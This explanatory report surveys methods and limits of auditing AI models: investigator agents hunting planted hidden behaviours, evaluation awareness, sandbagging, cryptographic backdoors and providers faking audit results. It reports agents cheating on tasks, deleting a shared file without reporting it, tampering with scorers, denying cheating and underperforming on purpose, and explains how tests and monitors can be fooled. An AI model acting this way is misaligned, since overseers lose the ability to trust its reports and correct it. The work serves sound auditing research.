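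They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method used examples of answers that revealed nothing. The stronger method also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions produced 56 models.

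The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the target, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge model decided that any of the ten was correct. The researchers tested 13 configurations, running each one 16 times per model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

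| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | What the tool did | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Petri summaries | Described 50 conversations between Petri and the target | 30.9% |
| Automated text completion | Had the target continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | Had the target write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | Supplied the opening words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
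| Honesty steering (white-box) | Changed the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all get the model to write something other than a normal answer, and it may not have learned to censor this kind of text. In one case, the agent using ordinary chat rarely discovered that a model praised only Anthropic's researchers. When automated user sampling made the model write users' messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies and found the favouritism. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

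None of the white-box tools did as well overall as these three. The five white-box tools did help with some of the easier targets, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. With the stronger training, they did worse on average than ordinary chat. White-box access also includes the ability to send queries, so the result concerns these particular tools and how well the agent used them.

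The best tool, automated text completion, succeeded in 58.0% of runs on average, but its success rate varied widely between targets. On document-trained models, it was 86.6% with the milder training against confessing and 82.6% with the stronger training. The overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on the models that learned from demonstrations. On the hardest group, which learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

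Sheshadri and colleagues note that continuing plain text resembles the way the document-trained models learned their behaviours. Nobody knows whether a harmful tendency in a commercial model would resemble either kind of planted behaviour. A tendency that develops gradually during ordinary training might be harder to detect, because deliberate training on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer signs.

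Several features of the test make an auditor's task look easier than it is. The agent knew there was a behaviour to find, and a run could count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was right. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the test can't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a harmless model. The results also include 12 models that the researchers had used to improve the tools, which may slightly inflate those tools' scores.

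The three best tools are black-box in that they don't use the model's internals, but they require control over the format in which the model receives text. An ordinary chat service puts each message into a fixed format that marks it as the user's, and a customer can't remove those marks or write the beginning of the model's reply (prefilling). Some APIs have allowed prefilling, but Meridian Labs turns it off by default in Petri because many of the most capable models no longer accept it. For an auditor limited to system prompts and messages, the 35.5% is a better guide than the 58.0%.

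### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often fail to use a tool, or use it badly. The basic text-completion tool required the agent to write each piece of text itself, and in two-thirds of runs the agent never tried it. With basic prefilling, the agent often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. The three basic tools gave success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, about the same as ordinary chat. The automated versions did much better because a separate model wrote many varied inputs and gave the agent all the results at once.

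A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the target model about a third as many questions as agents with ordinary chat. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them that were unrelated to the planted behaviours, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering caused a similar problem because it often made models report faults they didn't have.

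Even so, the summaries helped with some behaviours. One group of models agreed with users who were wrong. The agent identified this in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. But for models that withheld information when users might harm animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without them. An auditor might therefore do better to run both kinds of investigation separately and combine the findings.

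Finally, the agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A white-box tool detected signals related to the format of programming tests, but agents asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

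Because of this gap, showing that an auditing tool's output contains the answer doesn't establish that an auditor who doesn't already know the answer would recognise it. The 2026 results are for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. An auditor can test the agent and tool together on models with known faults before using them on one whose faults are unknown.

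### Comparing models from outside

Searches produce different attacks for different models, which makes the models hard to compare. An auditor who mainly wants to compare models can give them all the same situations and count how often each one misbehaves. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, does this with 17 tests. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

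One of the tests measures how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, reported as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan also counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the program that scores the task.

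The rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The report also says that most public safety data on AI models comes from their developers. Gray Swan's figures let outsiders compare models from competing providers without relying on each provider's choice of tests.

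With only 25 scenarios, the large differences are much more reliable than the small ones. If the scenarios were a random sample of the tasks that agents perform, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of about 54 percentage points for the difference between two models. The 62-point difference between the highest and lowest rates exceeds even this very cautious margin. The 3.3-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario in which Claude cheated in about four-fifths of the runs and GPT-6.2 Astra never did.

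However, the 0.8% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats on real tasks, because the scenarios are not a random sample. Other tasks may give it more reason or opportunity to cheat. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) describes AISI's tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

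The tracker also shows large differences between models from the same provider. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A company that chose an agent by its maker's reputation could therefore see much more or much less cheating than it expected.

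## Behaviour that appears only under conditions the tests miss

A search can find a harmful behaviour only if one of its queries contains the condition that sets it off, called the trigger. The trigger could be a password or a topic in the input, or signs that the input comes from a real user rather than an auditor. If the tests rarely contain the trigger, a dangerous system can produce the same audit results as a safe one.

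### How far off an estimate from random tests can be

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* calculates how wrong an auditor's estimate of risk can be in this situation. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one. They behave identically unless the input contains the trigger, which makes the unsafe model do harm. The calculation uses four quantities:

- **e** is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger.
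- **d** is the share of inputs in real use that contain it.
- **L** is the extra harm the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **m** is the number of test queries, which the auditor draws at random.

The auditor must estimate the average harm per input in real use without knowing which of the two models is under test. The argument runs as follows:

1. In real use, the unsafe model does dL more harm on average than the safe one.
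2. All m test queries miss the trigger with probability (1 − e)^m.
3. When they all miss, both models give the same answers, so the auditor has to give the same estimate for either one.
4. That estimate can't be close to both true values. For at least one of the models, it must be wrong by dL/2 or more. If both models are equally likely, the auditor has at least a 50% chance of facing that one.
5. Multiplying these together gives an average error of at least (1 − e)^m × 1/2 × dL/2, which is (dL/4)(1 − e)^m.

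Because this is an average over the two models, the expected error must be at least this large for one of them. It can be zero for the other. For example, an auditor who calls every model safe makes no errors on safe models.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in half of real inputs, and always turns a harmless answer into a harmful one. Then e is 0.0001, d is 0.5 and L is 1. If the auditor sends 1,000 queries, the chance that they all miss the trigger is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The minimum error is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 11 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers.

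That figure is cautious. The true failure rates are 0% for the safe model and 50% for the unsafe one, so an auditor who sees no failures and estimates 25% will be off by 25 percentage points in either case. An auditor who follows the earlier zero-failure rule can be further off, because the rule puts the failure rate below 0.3%. This is correct for the test inputs, but the unsafe model fails on half of its real inputs.

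The shares e and d can differ without anyone intending it. *Fundamental Limits* gives the example of a self-driving car tested with very little snow and bought by someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Another example is a chatbot that receives few abusive messages in testing but many from some of its users. In cases like these, a few realistic inputs are more useful than thousands of unrealistic ones. If half of real inputs contain the trigger, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including it.

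### Auditors who choose their own queries

Most auditors choose queries using what they know about the system and adjust them as the answers come in. For them, the corresponding bound is (eL/4)(1 − me). In the example above, this is 0.0001/4 × 0.9, or about 0.00002, which is roughly 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random queries and too small to matter in practice.

The bound is so small because the proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs. Every query then has the same chance of hitting it, so choosing queries cleverly doesn't help. But this also makes the trigger just as rare in real use as in testing, so the unsafe model does very little extra harm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a thoughtful auditor, who can decide to test a self-driving car in snow, for example, would miss a trigger that is common in real use.

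*Fundamental Limits* gets a large error for these auditors only by assuming that cryptography hides the trigger. Some mathematical functions seem to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, although nobody has proved that such functions exist. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs that can't be constructed without the key, and the key holder supplies the inputs in real use. Every real input can then contain the trigger, while an auditor without the key has almost no chance of finding one. The proof also requires that the auditor can't compute the function even in its easy direction, since that would be enough to construct a trigger. This models deliberate sabotage by someone who controls both the system and its inputs, rather than an unintentional gap in the tests, such as a lack of snow.

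In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had earlier proved that someone who controls only a model's training can plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that no auditor with realistic computing power can find through queries. This proof also depends on cryptographic assumptions.

Both results show that such triggers are possible, so queries alone can't prove that a model from an untrustworthy provider has no backdoor. They don't show how likely a backdoor is, and *Fundamental Limits* says that its bounds do not imply that ordinary models contain hidden triggers. Practical backdoors may also be easier to find than those in the proofs, which lack the regularities that existing defences look for, such as trigger inputs that resemble one another or a behaviour that disappears after a small change to the input. The behaviours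 planted for AuditBench had no cryptographic protection, and an AI investigator found many of them through conversation.

### An unequal comparison with white-box access

*Fundamental Limits* also argues that white-box access gets around these barriers. The auditor uses a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations and reports whether the trigger is active. The number of inputs that is enough for a good estimate is:

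18/(g²t²) × ln(12/h)

Here t is the margin of error, and h is the chance that the error exceeds it. The probe's quality, g, is the share of triggers it detects plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. If both shares are 90%, g is 0.8. For a margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 62,000 inputs from real use and as many test inputs.

However, only the white-box auditor in these theorems can sample inputs from real use. If a black-box auditor had the same inputs, and the harm were visible in the system's answers, it could score those answers directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 queries would then give the same margin without a probe. The white-box auditor's advantage here therefore comes from having realistic inputs. Seeing inside a model may help in other ways, but these theorems don't prove that it does.

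### A setting that changes the result

A trigger may be outside the input text. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained two small open-weight models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. He then tested whether they sought more resources for themselves, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests.

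One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the effect of training on harmful advice. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan turned reasoning off, the same model behaved worse as the share of harmful advice rose.

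Businesses often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. An auditor who tests only the default setting could pass a model that misbehaves for those businesses, and more queries at that setting wouldn't help, because e in the theorem is zero. But this trigger is easy to check once an auditor thinks of it, and Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning both on and off.

### How well models recognise tests

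Safety researchers worry most about behaviour triggered by the absence of a test. A model with evaluation awareness can recognise when it is being tested. If it behaved well only then, any input that looked like real use would be a trigger, and e would be the share of tests that the model mistook for real use. The danger would grow as the model made that mistake less often.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured this in 37 open-weight models from seven families. The models judged whether each of 500 conversations came from a test or from real use. The researchers scored them by AUC, the measure described earlier, on which guessing gives 0.5.

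Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to chance. But size mattered less than training: models tuned to follow instructions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than untuned versions from the same family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

Much of this ability was sensitivity to format. Test questions often have a distinctive layout, such as lettered answer options. Nayan and colleagues separated layout from purpose in a second set of 5,733 prompts, which included some real requests laid out like test questions and some tests written casually. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, no better than guessing.

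A model that often mistakes tests for real use would find it hard to hide misbehaviour from an auditor. If it mistakes 30% of tests for real use, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 97% chance that it will mistake at least one of ten tests and behave as it would with a real user. The mistakes may not be independent if the auditor writes all ten tests from one template, because the model may recognise every one by the same clue.

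The largest of these open models had 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may be better at spotting tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, includes results from AISI. When shown two conversations, Opus 4.6 picked out the simulated one 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

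### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models simply behaved better in tests, these two statements should have had opposite effects. The models may have become more careful because both statements suggested that the answer mattered.

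The effect of framing varied widely between models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant change. When the researchers scored responses by keywords instead of using a judge model, only one of the 140 changes was significant.

Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair described as real and the other as hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the request was described as hypothetical. But compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. An auditor who counted only refusals would have overstated the effect on safety.

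Other researchers have directly changed models' internal signals of test awareness, and their results differ. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing signals associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. This suggests that its ordinary test results made it look somewhat safer than it was. Nayan and colleagues found the reverse in Llama 3.1 8B, which became more likely to comply with harmful requests when they shifted its activations towards "test". *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, by Abdelnabi and Salem, also describes models that comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences. Tests would overstate the danger of models like these.

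These experiments may also have changed more than test awareness. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues identified 5,000 neurons (small units of a network) whose activity differed most when a model's reasoning mentioned being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated such mentions and, in one model, QwQ-32B, also reduced refusals of harmful requests.

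Suppressing these neurons may have reduced refusals because the model refuses more when it thinks it is in a test. But refusals also fell when the model had not mentioned a test, and the mentions accounted for only 4–10% of the decrease. About half of the decrease came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, so suppressing them was partly like weakening the model's safety training, which would increase harmful answers whether or not the model recognised the test. The rest could come from recognition that the model never stated.

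Kaplan checked whether test recognition had affected his own study and found that the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others. He concluded that it probably hadn't shaped his results, but he couldn't rule it out. This evidence doesn't support a general correction for test awareness, because the effect differs between models in both direction and size.

### An evaluator that declined to give a verdict

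Test awareness has already prevented one audit from reaching a conclusion. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave early versions of the model to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for misaligned behaviour, on January 24 and 26, 2026. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for the system card, preliminary testing found no serious misalignment, but the model often said that it might be in a test.

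Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It gave no formal assessment, partly because of the model's behaviour and partly because those experiments would have taken a long time to develop. The summary says that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Reporting only that no serious misalignment had appeared would have been accurate about the tests but misleading, because it would not have shown how the model behaves in real use.

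AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5. But when AISI asked the models directly whether a single interaction was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 said yes to 45.5% of the simulated ones, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 15% for Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who looked only at the first set of figures might therefore underestimate the newer model's awareness of tests. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 is good at distinguishing tests from real use but "not consistently forthright" about it. Its later system card for Claude Opus 4.8 still mentions "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

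The responses of open-weight models are also a poor guide to their test awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, ran 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times each on six such models. For every model, at least 93.9% of the responses contained no sign of test awareness. Yet the researchers could use each model's activations to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. The prompts whose activations looked most test-like were not reliably the ones that led a model to mention a test.

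Asking a model afterwards whether it took a prompt for a test doesn't settle the matter either, because the question may prompt it to consider the possibility for the first time. To study this problem, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without discussing tests in its reasoning. How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the model was told. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally, 94.3% when the instructions described an evaluation, and none when the instructions said this was not an evaluation.

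Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict from the model's activations when the sign would appear. The best versions of three kinds of white-box tool had typical AUCs of 0.63 to 0.72, and on some sets of prompts they did no better than guessing. The researchers consider this an easy case because the model responded to obvious clues. So even an auditor with white-box access can't yet reliably tell whether a model silently recognised a particular test.

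### Making tests harder to recognise

Since auditors can't reliably detect test awareness, they can try to reduce the clues that distinguish a test from real use. In a simulated test, these clues might be in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a software tool, or in the task itself.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) modified Petri, the investigator tool described earlier, to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with the same kinds of tools and messages. In this simulation, models carried out ordinary tasks taken from AISI's own use of Claude Code. When asked to tell the simulated sessions from records of real use, most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right only 62% of the time.

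In their main audit, Souly and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and three Claude models, acting as research assistants at an AI company, would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four. But despite the realistic environment, the Claude models tested for recognition could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it.

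Some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable, because real chances to sabotage safety research are rare. Souly and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour in a simulation can still be informative if a real opportunity would look equally suspicious, since the model might suspect a test there too. But they say that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught, and their scenarios would miss that behaviour.

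An auditor with only black-box access can measure how much the appearance of a test affects the results. Nayan and colleagues recommend sending each request in both a test-like and an ordinary form, after checking that the two mean the same. This is a paired test that varies the style of the prompt. Harmless requests serve as a control for random variation, which averaged 0.14 percentage points in their study. If the model responds very differently to the two forms, test results may not carry over to real use. A small difference is less informative, because the model may have recognised both forms as tests.

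### Sandbagging

A model can also make a test misleading by performing below its real ability, which is called sandbagging. Providers use tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model sandbags on these tests, they could release it with too few safeguards.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an AISI study, tested whether auditors could detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm the models' real ability. The other three always performed at full ability but could have odd behaviours that didn't affect their scores. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

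| | What the auditors could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | Read answers, try different prompts, probe activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Phase two | Also train the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In phase one, the auditors caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. They relied mainly on black-box methods, although they had some white-box access. The activation probes correctly indicated deception in one model but also gave false positives. In phase two, training helped the auditors find the sandbagger they had missed.

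Guessing by coin toss would classify at most one model correctly about 19% of the time. The phase-one sample is therefore too small to show that the auditors' methods were worse than guessing, but the result gives no sign that the methods worked. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, black-box methods mostly succeeded, although the auditors missed one of the two sandbaggers.

Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test task, every sandbagging model returned to its full performance on that task. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor deciding on safeguards may not need that proof, because the restored score shows what the model can do.

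The demonstration had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming, because training on other tasks neither removed the sandbagging nor reliably revealed it. An auditor therefore needs permission to train the model and at least one correct answer from that task.

Taylor and colleagues planted the sandbagging directly, as a malicious provider might. They say a model that began to sandbag on its own might be easier to catch if its reasoning revealed the plan, or harder if it resisted the training. The password may also have made full performance easier to restore than it would be in such a model. All the tests had clear right answers, and both sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The results don't show how often auditors would catch sandbagging in general, because the study used ten models across the two rounds and a single team of auditors.

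## How a provider can pass an audit without changing its system

Sandbagging comes from the model, but a provider can also deliberately mislead an auditor. It can alter the answers the auditor receives, or answer truthfully and change the system after the audit.

A Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents describes one such case (Carrier Management, 2025). In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset by obvious scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including celebrity endorsements faked with AI. Meta, which owns both services, feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could also reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

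The regulators were judging Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its services. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, the staff found fewer than 100 scam ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries, based on what regulators there might search for.

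Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its services as well as from the library. The deletions removed some real scams, but they also made the regulators' searches a poor measure of the scams that remained. If the regulators' search terms matched one scam ad in ten, deleting every match would remove 10% of the scams and reduce the regulators' count to zero.

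Meta's handling of scam ads is still under investigation in Europe. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reported a preliminary finding on December 3 that Meta violates the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, by failing to protect users from these ads.

### The audit as a game

The Ad Library is a database and not an AI model, but an AI provider can have the same two advantages: it can predict or recognise the auditor's queries, and it controls the answers. Using them to make an unfair system look fair is a form of fairwashing. Researchers study it as a game:

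1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the demographic parity gap, and the largest gap that will pass. The provider knows both.
2. The auditor sends the audit set, and the provider recognises the queries as an auditor's.
3. The provider looks at its system's true answers and decides whether to alter any of them.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the answers received and passes or fails the system. Ordinary users continue to get the true answers.

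These rules fit an official audit better than an undercover one. Regulators currently have to notify providers before an audit, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025). *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) reports that audits in the EU also run through dedicated interfaces in practice. A provider can assume that anything sent through such an interface comes from an auditor.

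The game is usually a worst case for the auditor, because the provider sees every query before answering any. An auditor who sends queries one at a time gives the provider less information to plan with.

### How few answers have to change

Suppose a lender's system would fail an audit if the lender reported the system's real answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how many of those answers the lender must change to pass.

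Changing one answer affects only one group's approval rate, and it moves that rate by 1 divided by the number of people from that group in the audit set. A single change therefore reduces the gap by at most 1/n, where n is the size of the smaller group. To bring the gap down to the tolerance, the provider must change at least this many answers, rounded up:

(gap − tolerance) × n

If an audit set has 400 people, half from each group (n = 200), and the gap in approval rates exceeds the audit's limit by 1 percentage point, the provider can hide the excess by changing 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. For example, it could approve two more applicants from the group with the lower approval rate, which raises that rate by 1 percentage point.

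This example makes the audit look more fragile than it is. With 200 people per group and approval rates near 50%, chance alone can move the measured gap by about 10 points in either direction, so a careful auditor wouldn't fail a provider over 1 point. But a provider can hide an excess of 10 points by changing only 20 answers, or 5% of the audit set. If one group has 40 of the 400 people, changing four answers in that group is enough.

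Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues also applied the formula to models they trained on real data. The table shows how many answers a provider would have to change to hide half of each model's gap.

| Data and groups compared | True gap | Audit set | Smaller group | Answers to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants, by race | 16.4 points | 1,389 | 473 | 39 |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 2.8 points | 6,750 | 2,675 | 38 |
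| Social media posts, by language | 0.8 points | 18,225 | 1,519 | 7 |

The last audit set is the largest, but it needs the fewest changes because its gap is small and one group makes up only about 8% of the posts. An auditor can make manipulation harder by including equal numbers of posts from each group.

The formula doesn't depend on the type of model, because the provider can replace individual answers without retraining the model. In the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, changing 510 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 48,048 answers, about 1%, would have reduced the gap to zero. A provider could find applications that were identical except for the name and give each pair the same answer, without having to guess anyone's race.

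When the groups are harder to match, the provider can borrow methods from fairness research. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that techniques designed to correct unfair decisions can also be used to fake compliance. The provider would apply the correction only to the auditor's queries.

The same reasoning works for a failure rate, except that each changed answer moves the rate by 1 divided by the number of queries in the whole audit set. If a chatbot gives 30 harmful answers to 1,000 queries, the provider has to replace ten of them to meet a 2% limit, or all 30 if the rule forbids harmful answers altogether.

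### Why the answers don't reveal the alteration

An auditor might hope to notice that some of the answers are false. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the auditor has no source of information except the provider's answers. The proof considers what the provider can do with a given audit set:

- If the true answers meet the standard, the provider returns them.
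- If they don't, the provider looks for other answers to the same queries that do, and returns those.
- If no such answers exist, every system would fail on this audit set, including a fair one, so the audit can't distinguish between them.

In the second case, a fair system could have given the same answers. Suppose a fair lender would approve 100 of the 200 men in an audit set and 92 of the 200 women. An unfair lender whose system approves the same 100 men but only 80 of those 92 women can change 12 rejections to approvals and return the same answers as the fair lender. The auditor then has the same evidence about both lenders and must reach the same verdict. Sending more queries doesn't help, because the provider can alter those answers too.

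The researchers demonstrated this in a simulation with US income data. Their model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and women received a positive prediction 0.24 times as often as men, far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Once the simulated provider had changed 32% of the negative answers for women to positive, an auditor who saw only the provider's answers concluded that the model was fair.

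This alteration is much larger than those in the earlier examples because the model was so unfair. An auditor who knew the people's real incomes might well have noticed it, and the proof doesn't cover auditors with that kind of outside knowledge.

However, outside knowledge may not help if the provider has it too. Suppose an auditor rejects any set of answers that disagrees too much with a public dataset of past loans. The provider can use the same dataset to find answers that match it closely enough and also meet the fairness standard. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider who knows what the auditor would find plausible can always do this, as long as at least one plausible system is fair. The proposed remedies therefore rely on knowledge the auditor keeps private, a second source of answers, or a way to hide which queries count.

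Comparisons of this kind have revealed discrepancies. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official API differed significantly from what its public interface showed. Scientists also found inconsistencies in data that Meta had shared with them for research. During a study of political polarisation on Facebook, the recommendation algorithm changed without notice. None of this proves that the companies intended to deceive, since software errors and routine updates can have the same effect. In the Ad Library case, the evidence of intent came from Meta's internal documents, which the regulators could not have found by searching the library.

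### Truthful answers followed by a different model

A provider can also answer every query truthfully, pass the audit and then switch to another model. The auditor could catch a careless switch by repeating its queries, but the provider can choose a model that gives the same answers to those queries and different answers to other queries.

Yan and Zhang designed their method for choosing queries, described earlier, partly to limit this kind of switch. The **version space** is the set of models, within the family the provider is known to use, that agree with every answer in the audit. The provider can switch to any of them without contradicting those answers. An audit is **manipulation-proof** if every model in the version space has a gap within a set margin of the auditor's estimate.

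Suppose a lender approves everyone above a certain income, and the threshold is one of 100 multiples of $1,000. An auditor who keeps halving the range can find the threshold with seven queries. The provider then can't switch to another threshold without contradicting one of its answers. Seven random queries would usually leave many possible thresholds.

Random sampling can give an accurate estimate of the gap between two groups' approval rates and still leave the provider free to change that gap after the audit. Yan and Zhang give an example in which the system always rejects one group and the auditor tests a random half of the other. Suppose the second group has 800 people and the system would reject all of them. The auditor queries 400, finds that all are rejected, and correctly estimates a gap of zero. After the audit, the provider can approve the 400 people who were not queried, which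 creates a gap of 50 percentage points without changing any of the audited answers.

This assumes that the model family is flexible enough to give the untested people any combination of answers. With a less flexible family, well-chosen queries can restrict the provider much more. Yan and Zhang calculate the number of queries needed by treating the audit as a contest. The auditor picks the most useful query, and an opponent gives the least helpful answer that some model in the family could have produced. If V is the current version space and ε is the allowed error, the cost is:

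- Cost(V) = 0, if the gaps of the models in V differ by no more than 2ε
- Cost(V) = 1 + the smallest, over all queries, of the larger Cost(V′) among the possible answers, otherwise

Here V′ is what remains of the version space after the answer. When V is the whole family, no deterministic strategy can guarantee success with fewer than Cost(V) queries. But calculating Cost(V) is impractical for most families. Yan and Zhang also propose a faster, randomised method, but the auditor must repeatedly train models from the family, which would take a great deal of computation for large ones.

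### When choosing queries carefully doesn't help

In their 2024 paper, Godinot and colleagues ask what happens when a model family is so flexible that it can produce any combination of answers. The answer to one query then says nothing about the answer to any other. After the audit, the distance between the largest and smallest gaps that the provider could create is:

2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

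The 2 appears because a gap can be anywhere from −1, when only one group gets favourable outcomes, to 1, when only the other does. If the auditor queries 10% of each group, the possible gaps still cover a range of 1.8. To reduce the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to query 95% of each group.

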